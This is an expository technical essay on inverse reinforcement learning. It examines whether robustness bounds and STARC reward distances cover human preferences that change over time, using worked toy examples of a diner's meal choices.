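# Do robustness bounds for reward inference cover changing preferences?

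## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a robustness bound promises

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000. Engineers use the technique when they can demonstrate a task but cannot write down a good objective for it, and biologists have used it to study animals. It can also be used to learn what people care about, which the literature calls preference elicitation. The standard of success depends on the use. An engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert can accept an inferred objective that the expert would not recognise, provided the copy is good, but someone who wants to know the expert's preferences needs an objective that matches them.

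Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences turn into actions, and every available assumption is wrong to some degree. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred preferences are badly wrong too. A robustness bound limits the error in the inferred preferences for a given kind of mistake in the assumption, and they prove that no useful bound exists for several kinds of mistake. Their analysis treats preferences as fixed, but real preferences change. It is not obvious whether such a change is another kind of mistaken assumption, which the existing theorems would cover, or something outside their scope. Answering that first requires knowing exactly what a robustness bound promises.

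### States, rewards and policies

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and a finite set of actions. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s' for each state s and action a. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s') to every transition and represents the person's preferences. A discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

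A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The policies here are stationary, which means that these probabilities do not change over time. The value of a policy, J(π), is the expected total discounted reward from following it. Every reward function therefore ranks all policies by J. A reward function that gives every policy the same J, such as a constant reward, is called trivial.

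Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

### Three models of how people act on a reward

A behavioural model maps a reward function to the policy that a person with that reward would follow. Most work in the field uses one of three such models. The oldest is optimality, in which the person takes only the actions with the highest Q\* in each state. When several actions tie, Skalse and Abate adopt the convention that the person picks among them with equal probability.

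The other two models allow for error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same ground, write both out in full. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a in state s with probability

exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a')),

where the sum runs over all available actions a'. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a greater one. The positive number β goes by the name of temperature, although a higher β makes choices less noisy.

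The third model is maximal causal entropy. Here the person maximises the expected discounted sum of R plus a bonus α H(π(s)), where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the person spreads probability over the actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in place of β and with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q\*. The soft version solves

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ α log Σ exp(Q_soft(S', a') / α) ],

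with S' the random next state. The difference from Boltzmann rationality lies in how the person regards the future. The Boltzmann formula weighs today's options as if all later choices will be perfect. The entropy formula takes later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, whereas a traveller who might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures that kind of caution.

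None of these models is a serious account of human psychology, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. They cite work that finds detectable differences between data from human subjects and data generated from the models.

### A person with two options

A very small example will serve for most of what follows. There is one state, and in it a person chooses again and again between option A and option B. Whichever option the person takes, the state stays the same. Write θ for the difference in reward, R(A) − R(B), so that a positive θ means a preference for A. Because both options lead back to the same place, the future adds the same amount to Q\*(A) and Q\*(B), and only θ matters. With β = 1 the Boltzmann-rational probability of choosing A is

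P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

At θ = 2 the person picks A about 88 per cent of the time, and at θ = 0 exactly half the time. The maximal-causal-entropy model with α = 1 gives the same formula here, because with a single state there are no later situations to account for. Inverting the formula gives θ = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the observed frequency of choosing A.

The optimality model looks better in this example than it should, because the best actions generally reveal little about how a reward function ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour always leaves some rankings undetermined, except in an environment with one state and two actions, like the one in this example.

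### When the assumed model is not the real one

Skalse and Abate set the problem up as follows. There is a true reward function R\*. The person acts according to some behavioural model g, so the data show the policy g(R\*). The learning algorithm rests on a behavioural model f, which may be different, and it settles on a reward function R_h that explains the data under f:

f(R_h) = g(R\*).

If f and g differ, the assumed model is misspecified. The idealised set-up assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it leaves out how the algorithm searches, so the results apply to any algorithm that uses the model f. Any remaining error comes from misspecification or from f's inability to distinguish some reward functions.

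The two-option example shows how much the kind of mistake matters. Suppose a person has θ = 1 and chooses with β = 2, but the algorithm assumes β = 1. The person picks A 88 per cent of the time, so the algorithm infers θ = 2. The inferred preference is twice as strong as the real one, but it is for the right option. Now suppose the person is a contrarian who picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(θ)). The algorithm infers −θ, the reverse of the person's real preference. A definition of robustness has to distinguish between these two errors.

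Let d be a measure of distance between reward functions, and let ε be the error one is willing to accept. For Skalse and Abate, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g when four conditions hold for all reward functions R_1 and R_2 under consideration:

1. If f(R_1) = g(R_2), then d(R_1, R_2) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R_1) = f(R_2), then d(R_1, R_2) ≤ ε.
3. Im(g) ⊆ Im(f), where Im is the set of policies a model can produce.
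4. f ≠ g.

The first condition is the most important. If we take R_2 as the true reward and R_1 as the inferred one, it requires R_1 to be within ε of R_2 whenever R_1 explains data that R_2 produced.

The second condition excludes robustness by luck, though it can look redundant because it concerns the case in which the assumed model is correct. Skalse and Abate construct a case with four reward functions, in which R_1 is close to R_2 and R_3 is close to R_4, but R_2 and R_3 are far apart. The assumed model f sends both R_2 and R_3 to the same policy, so they cannot be told apart from that policy. The actual model g sends R_1 and R_2 to the policy that f associates with R_1, and R_3 and R_4 to the one that f associates with R_4. The first condition then holds, but only because g never produces the policy that f associates with both R_2 and R_3.

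The third condition requires the data to be possible under the assumed model. In the two-option example, a Boltzmann-rational person always has some chance of choosing the worse option. If the real person chooses A every time, no finite θ fits, and what the algorithm does next depends on details the theory doesn't cover.

The fourth condition, that f and g differ, is a formality, since otherwise there is no misspecification to be robust to. The conference paper states it in a weaker form, that f(R_1) ≠ g(R_2) for some R_1 and R_2, which almost any two models satisfy. The accompanying explanation and the restated definition in the longer paper make clear that Skalse and Abate mean f ≠ g.

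This is a worst-case definition, so a positive result holds for every reward function the person might have. One bad pair is enough for a negative result, even though the inference could still be fine for most people most of the time. Skalse and Abate relax the definition by applying its conditions only to a restricted set of reward functions. If the true reward lies in that set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm picks its answer from the set whenever it can, then ε-robustness on the set gives an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is hard to know which reward functions can safely be left out.

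### Why ordinary distance misleads

The bound's guarantee depends on the choice of d. Euclidean distance, the obvious candidate, does not reliably track how differently two reward functions rank policies. It lists each function's rewards for all transitions as one long vector and measures the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Multiplying a reward function by a million makes this distance enormous without changing how the function ranks policies. A tiny reward function and its negative are close to zero distance apart, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

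In the two-option example, rewards of (1, −1) for A and B give θ = 2, and rewards of (0.01, −0.01) give θ = 0.02. Both express a preference for A, yet the Euclidean distance between them is 1.4. The second pair is less than 0.03 from its negative, (−0.01, 0.01), which expresses a preference for B. Optimising that negative for a person whose true reward is (0.01, −0.01) would give them B every time, although they prefer A.

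### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances without this defect. They are computed by removing every difference between two reward functions that does not affect the ranking of policies, then measuring what remains. A theorem in this literature shows that every such difference is one of three kinds or a combination of them.

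Multiplication by a positive constant is the easiest to see. The next is potential shaping, which moves reward around in time. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace R by

R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose a person can go from a starting state to a final state either directly or through a middle state, with γ = 0.9. If Φ is 10 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere, shaping raises the reward for the step into the middle state by 9 and lowers the reward for the step out of it by 10. The loss comes one period later, so discounting reduces it to 9, and the detour is as attractive as before. The two changes cancel because the shaping and the person use the same γ.

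The last is S'-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of a single action. Two reward functions differ in this way if, for every state s and action a, the expected reward over the random next state S' is the same for both. If an action leads to one state a quarter of the time and to another the rest of the time, adding 3 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1 from the reward for the second leaves the expectation unchanged. Rewards on transitions that never happen can take any value. Redistribution depends on τ, just as shaping depends on γ.

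The distance that Skalse and Abate use throughout follows in three steps.

The first step finds the canonical form of each reward function. The canonical form of R, written c(R), is the function with the smallest Euclidean norm among all those that differ from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. It is unique because these functions form a flat subspace, which has a single point closest to the origin. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 4,096 entries, but the canonical forms occupy a space of only 96 dimensions. The norm of c(R), called the canonical size of R, measures how strongly the reward separates good policies from bad ones once the irrelevant parts are removed.

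The second step divides c(R) by its canonical size, giving it length 1. This removes positive scaling. If R is trivial, c(R) is zero and stays zero. We call the result s(R).

The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the results:

d(R_1, R_2) = ½ ‖s(R_1) − s(R_2)‖.

The two-option example has a single state, so shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards. Redistribution has no effect because each action has a single outcome. The smallest version of the reward is centred on zero, c(R) = (θ/2, −θ/2), with canonical size |θ|/√2. After normalisation, only the sign of θ remains.

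| θ | Probability of A | Canonical form | Canonical size | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | (1, −1) | 1.414 | (0.707, −0.707) |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.014 | (0.707, −0.707) |
| 0 | 0.500 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| −0.02 | 0.495 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | (−0.707, 0.707) |

The STARC distance between any two values of θ with the same sign is therefore 0. Between opposite signs it is 1, and between a preference of either sign and indifference it is 0.5. In richer environments the distance can also take intermediate values, but 0 still means that two rewards rank policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order, and any non-trivial reward is 0.5 from a trivial one.

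In the table, the reward functions for 0.02 and −0.02 are as far apart as any two can be, but the behaviour they produce differs by only one percentage point. Several of the negative theorems arise from this mismatch.

Skalse and Abate describe a STARC distance of 0.5 as roughly the distance between two orthogonal reward functions, meaning ones whose canonical forms are at right angles. However, their formula gives a distance of sin(φ/2) between two vectors of length 1 at an angle φ, which is about 0.71 for a right angle. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The slip doesn't affect any definition, but some of the theorems use 0.5 as a threshold, and it marks a somewhat smaller disagreement than the paper suggests.

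### From distance to regret

A distance between reward functions is of little interest in itself. What people care about is how much they lose if a machine optimises the inferred reward in place of the true one. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it limits that loss. Formally, there must be a positive constant U such that for all reward functions R_1 and R_2, and all policies π_1 and π_2 with J_2(π_2) ≥ J_2(π_1),

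J_1(π_1) − J_1(π_2) ≤ U · (max J_1 − min J_1) · d(R_1, R_2).

Here R_1 is the true reward and R_2 is the inferred one. A machine moves from policy π_1 to policy π_2 because π_2 does at least as well under R_2. The left-hand side is the regret, which is how much the person loses from the move, measured by R_1. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and the worst that could happen to the person. Normalised regret, which is regret as a fraction of that gap, is therefore at most U times the distance. The bound holds for any starting policy, including the best one. All STARC distances are sound.

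The definition requires only that some U exist, and U may differ from one environment to another. For the standard distance, U must be at least 2. To see this, let R_2 be trivial, so that every policy does equally well under it. A move from the person's best policy to the worst then satisfies the condition, and the normalised regret is 1 at a distance of 0.5. A guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 therefore does not limit regret through this inequality, because normalised regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. In the two-option example, U = 2 is exactly right, because there is no regret when the signs are equal and normalised regret can reach 1 when they are opposite.

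Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction. For some positive constant L, any two reward functions allow a move with normalised regret of at least L times their distance. A small distance is therefore necessary for safety as well as sufficient. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, which is a good reason to use STARC as the measure. Two earlier proposals, EPIC and DARD, lack these guarantees. EPIC is a particular problem here because two reward functions that differ only by S'-redistribution can be almost as far apart as EPIC allows, even though every standard behavioural model predicts the same behaviour for both.

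The experiments support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance is harder to estimate in larger settings. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but their sampling method gave about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2. The method still ranked the different reward functions correctly.

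Together, the two definitions turn a robustness bound into a practical guarantee. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g under the STARC distance, then any R_h that explains the data lies within ε of R\*, and the person loses at most a fraction Uε of what was at stake when a machine optimises R_h. This guarantee holds for the τ and γ used to define the distance. Skalse and Abate show that it does not generally carry over to a new environment, even when the behavioural model is correct.

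In this guarantee, R\* both produces the observed behaviour, through g, and determines how much the person has lost. As long as preferences stay fixed, the question of whether one function can do both doesn't arise.

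## When preferences change, and which reward counts as the true one

Every robustness theorem in Skalse and Abate assumes behavioural models that take one reward function and return one stationary policy. A person whose preferences drift has a sequence of reward functions, R_1, R_2 and so on up to R_T, and acts differently at different times. The equation f(R_h) = g(R\*) then has no obvious R\*, and g has no single policy to return. The theorems do not apply to drift until someone decides which reward function counts as R\* and which policy g returns.

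Work in the field commonly assumes that people stay the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) points out that models of near-optimal behaviour tend to assume a policy that does not change over time. Some newer methods drop this assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward that varies over time, but needs extra structure, such as a preference for as few switches as possible, to choose among the many reward sequences that fit the same behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks a reward that jumps at random, using an algorithm whose step size never shrinks, so it keeps adjusting. Standard methods still fit one reward function to all the data and use it unchanged, and a robustness bound would have to limit their error.

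### When the change happens

Preferences can change after data collection ends. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If the assistant learned her preferences before she changed her mind, its data came from one reward function and one policy, so the theorems apply to that inference unchanged. The difficulty is that what Alice wants now differs from what she wanted then.

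Preferences can also change during data collection. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* gives the example of a listener who may not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. The same paper describes a person who gets quicker with practice while demonstrating a task to a robot. That person's behaviour changes, but what they want may not, so a change in behaviour does not prove that preferences have changed.

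Finally, people can see a change coming and act in advance. Someone who expects to be vegetarian by next year may not bother learning to cook a roast, even though she prefers meat today. The value of learning depends on her future rewards as well as her present one, so her policy at time t is not f(R_t) under any of the standard models. She behaves a little like someone who cares less about the future, so this effect could be mistaken for a wrong discount factor. The example with one state and two options cannot show the effect, because today's choice doesn't affect what is available tomorrow.

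Within a year, one person's preferences can change both during and after data collection, and the person can also anticipate a change. These cases affect different parts of reward inference. A change after collection leaves the data intact but makes the inferred reward out of date. A change during collection mixes several policies in the data. Anticipating a change alters how the person's reward relates to their action at each moment.

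### Which reward the estimate should match

For example, a diner might turn vegetarian halfway through the data. At every meal she chooses between a meat dish and a vegetable dish, and θ is her reward for meat minus her reward for vegetables. In the first half θ = 4, and with β = 1 she picks meat 98 per cent of the time. In the second half θ = −2, and she still picks meat 12 per cent of the time because the Boltzmann-rational model gives every option some probability. Overall she picks meat at 55 per cent of meals, so an algorithm that ignores the dates infers θ = 0.20, a slight preference for meat.

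| Target reward | θ | STARC distance from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: at the start of the data | 4 | 0 |
| Current: at the end of the data | −2 | 1 |
| Final: at the end of the machine's use, if she stays vegetarian | −2 | 1 |
| Averaged: the mean over the data | 1 | 0 |

The estimate is perfect by two of these standards and as wrong as possible by the other two, and we can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. The diner's case fits this definition. They add that including the person's changing state of mind in the states of the decision process would not resolve the ambiguity. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find a serious fault in each.

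The initial reward appeals to people who worry that a machine might gain from changing its user's preferences. But it holds people to wants they have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that optimises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Alice, by contrast, asked in advance for her later requests to be refused. The initial reward is a reasonable target when the person meant to bind themselves, but it is hard to defend otherwise.

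The case for treating the final reward as the true one is that people refine what they want over time and judge best in hindsight. But nobody can observe the final reward when the algorithm makes its estimate.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) treat the current reward as the true one. They study language models trained once on stored human preferences and then released. They observe that the reward that is current when the data ends becomes the initial reward once the model is in use, since future users will be dealing with a model fitted to past preferences.

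Their experiments tested what happens when a model is trained without regard to dates but judged against current preferences. In one, they gave each of 10,000 response pairs a date from 1 to 100, used one scoring model to label the preferred response before a change point and another after it, and tested the trained model at date 101. When the change came late and affected most pairs, ordinary training learned the old preferences, because most of the data reflected them. Across this and a similar experiment, its accuracy was up to 20 per cent lower than that of a method that gave older data less weight. The same model would have looked successful if tested against the old labels. The drift was artificial, so the experiments do not show how fast real preferences change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that after a switch in reward, the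 best old examples can mislead systems that imitate successful past behaviour.

The averaged reward looks like a fair compromise, and it has some theoretical support. Carroll and colleagues discuss an objective called real-time reward, which judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. With a single state, judging a machine's fixed policy by real-time reward over a given period gives the same result as judging it by the mean reward for that period. With several states, the results can differ if some states become more common over time.

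A worse problem is that averaging requires strengths of preference to be comparable across time. Skalse and Abate report that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any mistake about β, since a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. Averaging removes that robustness, a consequence they do not discuss. Suppose the diner's β was really 4 in the first half and 1 in the second. The same meals now imply θ = 1 followed by θ = −2, so the mean is −0.5 and favours vegetables. The estimate of 0.20, which was perfectly right before, is now perfectly wrong, although the data have not changed.

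Even when β is known, inferring a reward from pooled behaviour may not recover the averaged reward. If the diner had turned vegetarian 40 per cent of the way through, her mean θ would be 0.4, in favour of meat. But she would have chosen meat at only 46 per cent of meals, so the algorithm would infer a preference for vegetables. The probability of choosing meat cannot rise above 1, so her very strong early preference affects the inference little more than a moderately strong one would have.

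The current reward is the most defensible default for learning what a person wants. Using it doesn't require comparing the strength of preferences at different times or predicting future ones, and it gives the person's latest judgement its usual authority.

### Pooling behaviour into one policy

Choosing a target settles what R\* means. The right-hand side of the equation still needs a single stationary policy, and the natural candidate is the averaged policy. Divide the data into periods, let π_k be the person's policy in period k, and let n_k(s) be the number of visits to state s in that period. Then

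π̄(a | s) = Σ_k w_k(s) π_k(a | s), with w_k(s) = n_k(s) / Σ_j n_j(s).

Each state has its own weights, because a period counts towards the average in a state only as far as the person was there.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) justify this construction in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. They count expected visits, weighting a visit t steps into an episode by γ^t, and divide the count for each state-action pair by the count for that state. They prove that the resulting stationary policy produces exactly the same expected visits, weighted this way, as the original policy, however the original depended on time or history. The result also covers a person who changes only between episodes, if we treat each episode as following one of the recorded policies, drawn at random. Their average depends on γ, whereas pooling the data without discounting counts early and late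 visits equally.

Applying the average to preference drift extends their result, but most algorithms already do this implicitly. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy models, the likelihood of the data depends only on how often the person took each action in each state. Given enough data, a maximum-likelihood fit that ignores dates therefore fits the average policy, π̄. Both models can also produce any policy that gives every action some chance. An average of such policies also gives every action some chance, so some reward function always explains the pooled behaviour. The optimality model cannot always explain it. If the diner always chose meat and then always chose vegetables, her pooled behaviour would fit that model only if the two periods contained exactly the same number of meals.

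The weights matter more than one might expect. Suppose the diner eats either in a canteen or at home, and where she eats next does not depend on what she ordered. Her tastes are the same in both places, with θ = 4 before she gives up meat and θ = −2 after. She eats 100 meals in each period, but she happens to start working from home at about the time she gives up meat.

| Place | Meals before | Meals after | Averaged probability of meat | Inferred θ |
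|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen | 90 | 10 | 0.896 | 2.15 |
| Home | 10 | 90 | 0.205 | −1.35 |
| Either, if she had split her meals evenly | 50 | 50 | 0.551 | 0.20 |

The algorithm infers that she likes meat in canteens and vegetables at home, which was never true of her. If moves between the two places are equally likely in either direction, the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of 0.62 from her initial reward, 0.78 from her current one, and 0.62 from the mean of the two. This time the estimate is inaccurate whichever of the three is taken as the true reward.

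Averaging also discards the order of events. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Every run has the same length, but under the averaged policy the length varies at random. With a fixed reward function, the expected total depends only on the visits, so this makes no difference, but it does matter when the reward function changes. If the diner's rewards are centred on zero and each meal in the one-state version is judged by her tastes at the time, her actual behaviour earns 1.34 per meal, because she ate meat when she liked it and mostly stopped when she didn't. The averaged policy earns 0.05, so it describes the person poorly even though it accurately describes what a date-blind algorithm fits.

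### One present, many pasts

Even with the target and the average fixed, g may not be a function, because two people with the same current reward can have different averaged policies. In the one-state example, two diners might both have had θ = 4 before and have θ = −2 today, but one turned vegetarian halfway through the data and the other a tenth of the way through. The algorithm infers θ = 0.20 for the first and −1.35 for the second.

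Skalse and Abate address a similar problem, in which a reward function has several equally good policies and nobody knows how the person chooses among them. Let G assign a set of policies to each reward function. An ordinary behavioural model g implements G if g(R) is in G(R) for every R. The assumed model f is robust to G if it is robust to every g that implements G.

They do not apply this to changing preferences, but the extension is straightforward. We need a limit on the amount of change, and Son and colleagues supply one in the form of a variation budget, which caps the sum of all changes from one time step to the next. It allows gradual drift and sudden reversals alike. Stated in terms of canonical forms, with the current reward as the target, the set is

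G_B(R) = { π̄ from R_1, …, R_T : R_T = R and Σ_t ‖c(R_{t+1}) − c(R_t)‖ ≤ B },

where the person acts on f(R_t) at each time t. Drift is then the only thing wrong with the model, and the person does not anticipate it. The diner's canonical form moves from (2, −2) to (−1, 1), so G_B includes her history only if B is at least 4.24. For a different target, one changes the condition R_T = R.

Each g requires a person's present tastes to determine their past ones. This may seem odd, but the definition does not depend on it. Every policy in G_B(R) belongs to some implementation, so robustness to all implementations amounts to checking every permitted history, one at a time. A history without any change is within every budget, so f itself implements G_B. We have to exclude this case because the fourth condition of the definition does not allow f to be robust to itself.

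Skalse and Abate also consider letting a behavioural model return a set of policies. They find this less satisfactory because the algorithm would have to observe the entire set, but it probably sees only one policy. The objection is stronger when preferences drift, since a person lives through only one history.

The assumption most open to challenge in Son and colleagues' work is that the budget B is a known constant. An analyst cannot estimate B from pooled data, because pooling discards the order of events. An analyst with dated records could try to estimate it, but would then have little reason to pool the data.

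## Change between data collection and use

Suppose that a person's preferences stay the same while all the data are collected, then change afterwards. The data then come from a single policy, so there are no periods to pool. Let R_old be the person's reward function during data collection, and R_new their reward function when a machine acts on the estimate. The machine should serve R_new, so R_new is the target reward. We also assume that the behavioural model f correctly describes how the person acted during data collection, so the only thing wrong with the estimate is that it is out of date.

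### Writing the change as a wrong behavioural model

In the definition of robustness, g takes the target reward and returns the policy in the data. To fit the change into this form, let t be the function that takes a person's new reward and returns their old one, so that t(R_new) = R_old. The data show f(R_old), and therefore

g(R_new) = f(t(R_new)), or g = f ∘ t for short.

The function t maps later preferences to earlier ones because the data come first and the target comes later. For the diner who turned vegetarian, t maps θ = −2 to θ = 4. If we observed her only before the change, she is mathematically equivalent to someone who wants vegetables but nearly always orders meat.

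Skalse and Abate do not discuss changing preferences, so this use of their framework is an extension. But their first theorem concerns models of exactly this form. It assumes that f gives two reward functions the same policy only if the distance between them is 0. Under that assumption, f is ε-robust to g exactly when we can write g as f ∘ t, where the function t satisfies

d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε for every reward function R under consideration,

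and g differs from f.

Suppose first that g = f ∘ t and that t moves no reward function by more than ε. If R_1 explains the data that R_2 produced, then f(R_1) = f(t(R_2)), so by assumption R_1 is at distance 0 from t(R_2). Since t(R_2) is within ε of R_2, R_1 is also within ε of R_2 by the triangle inequality. The other conditions in the definition follow directly.

Now suppose that f is ε-robust to g. Then f can produce every policy that g produces, so for each R we can pick a reward function t(R) that f maps to g(R). This gives g = f ∘ t, and robustness guarantees that t(R) is within ε of R.

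The assumption holds for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal-causal-entropy models under the STARC distance, because two reward functions produce the same policy under either model only if they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which never change the ranking of policies. Both models are therefore robust to a change in preferences after data collection exactly when R_old, the reward function during collection, is within STARC distance ε of R_new, the reward function after the change, for every R_new the person might have.

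As with pooled data, people with the same preferences today may have had different preferences in the past, so all permitted past preferences must be within ε of the present ones. The theorem also requires t(R) to stay within the set of reward functions under consideration. An analyst who restricts that set to tastes that seem plausible today may exclude the tastes that produced the data.

### What the guarantee adds

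The result is close to circular. With clean data and a correct model, the algorithm recovers R_old up to differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, so the estimate is as far from R_new as R_old is. To know that the estimate is within ε of what the person now wants, we must already know that their preferences have changed by no more than ε, and we cannot learn that from data collected before the change.

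The theorem provides a link to the regret bound, so if a machine optimises the old reward, the person loses at most a fraction Uε of what is at stake. The only small distance in the two-option example is 0, so we add fish to the diner's menu as a third option.

During data collection, her rewards for meat, fish and vegetables were (2, 1.8, 0). By the time the machine orders for her, they are (1.8, 2, 0). The STARC distance between the two is 0.091. The machine orders meat at every meal, although she would now rather have fish. She loses 0.2 per meal, which is 10 per cent of the gap of 2 between her best and worst dishes.

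The constant U depends on the environment, and we can calculate a suitable value for this menu. Subtracting one policy's probabilities from another's gives a vector of length at most √2. The canonical size of a reward function is at most 0.82 times the gap between its best and worst dish. If the angle φ between two canonical forms is at most a right angle, the regret is at most the product of √2, the canonical size and sin φ. Since sin φ is at most twice the STARC distance, U = 2.31 suffices. For larger angles the bound exceeds 1, so it holds automatically. For the diner this gives a limit of 21 per cent, about double her actual loss.

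The triangle inequality also applies when the behavioural model was wrong to begin with. If f is ε_1-robust to the way the person really acted, the estimate is within ε_1 of R_old. If R_old is also within ε_2 of R_new, the estimate is within ε_1 + ε_2 of R_new. So the error from a later change in preferences at worst adds to the error from the wrong behavioural model.

### How far a reward function can move

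Skalse and Abate also describe which transformations move every reward function by a STARC distance of at most ε. The canonical form c(R) can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. Two arrows at an angle φ are sin(φ/2) apart in STARC distance, so a distance of at most ε allows an angle of at most 2 arcsin(ε). The permitted directions therefore form a cone around the original arrow.

Now place a ball at the tip of the arrow, just large enough to touch the sides of the cone. Where it touches, the radius meets the side at a right angle. The arrow is the hypotenuse of the resulting triangle, so the radius is

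‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin(ε)).

Any change that stays inside the ball also stays inside the cone. A change that is inside the cone but outside the ball differs from one inside the ball only by a rescaling. The tolerated transformations are therefore moves of at most the ball's radius, combined with any amount of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling before and after.

For ε = 0.1, the cone extends 11.5 degrees from the arrow and the radius is 0.199 times the canonical size, so a reward function can move by about 20 per cent of its canonical size in any direction and stay within 0.1.

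The conference paper gives a different formula, sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)), which would allow a move of only 10 per cent at ε = 0.1. This formula is wrong because the proof omits the halving in the definition of the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate give the correct formula in the longer paper, with a full proof for ε below 0.5. The smaller radius is still safe, because every change it admits is within ε, but it excludes some changes that are also within ε. For example, it excludes the change in the diner's rewards, which moved by 18 per cent of their canonical size, a STARC distance of 0.091.

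The tolerance is proportional to canonical size, so an absolute change that is negligible for one person can be decisive for another. The diner's canonical size is 1.56, so at ε = 0.1 her rewards can move by up to 0.31. If all her rewards were a hundred times smaller, they could move by only 0.0031.

### Changes that do no harm

Some preferences change in strength but not in direction. If the diner's θ for meat over vegetables falls from 4 to 1, she goes from ordering meat 98 per cent of the time to 73 per cent, but she still prefers it. An estimate from the earlier period overstates the strength of her preference by a factor of four but still ranks every policy correctly.

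This is the same robustness to a wrong β, because multiplying every reward by 4 has the same effect on Boltzmann-rational behaviour as multiplying β by 4. Under the maximal-causal-entropy model, it has the same effect as dividing α by 4, and a wrong α is equally harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove both results in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even when the true β or α depends on the person's reward function. The estimates will therefore still rank policies correctly if people's preferences strengthen by different amounts depending on what they like.

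The same theorems also show that a wrong β is the only misspecification under which the Boltzmann-rational model always recovers the exact ranking, and that a wrong α is the only one for the entropy model. Apart from shaping and redistribution, which leave behaviour unchanged, a uniform change in strength is therefore the only change in preferences that preserves the ranking. For example, if the diner comes to like fish twice as much while her rewards for the other dishes stay the same, her ranking of some policies changes.

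The factor must also be positive. If a person was indifferent during data collection and has since come to care, their current preferences are at distance 0.5 from the estimate, and the data contain no information about what they now want. An otherwise harmless change in strength also matters if someone compares the inferred reward with something outside it, such as the price of a meal or another person's preferences.

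More changes are harmless if the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. By this standard, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any model that gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest. Applied to preference change, their result covers every change that leaves the best actions in each state the same. If the diner's rewards change from (2, 0.5, 0) to (2, 1.9, 0), meat is still her favourite, so a machine that always orders it loses her no reward, even though the STARC distance is 0.37.

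The weaker standard is enough only if the machine can optimise fully. Suppose it has to choose between ordering fish every time and ordering meat 30 per cent of the time and vegetables the rest. Under the old rewards, the mixture is worth 0.6 and fish 0.5. Under the new ones, the mixture is still worth 0.6 but fish is worth 1.9, so if the machine chooses the mixture, she loses 65 per cent of the difference in value between the best and worst meals. The STARC distance takes such choices into account.

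### Why the optimality model fails

None of this helps the optimality model. If the diner only ever orders meat, her rewards might be (2, 1.9, 0) or (2, 0, 1.9). The STARC distance between these rewards is 0.84, yet they produce the same behaviour.

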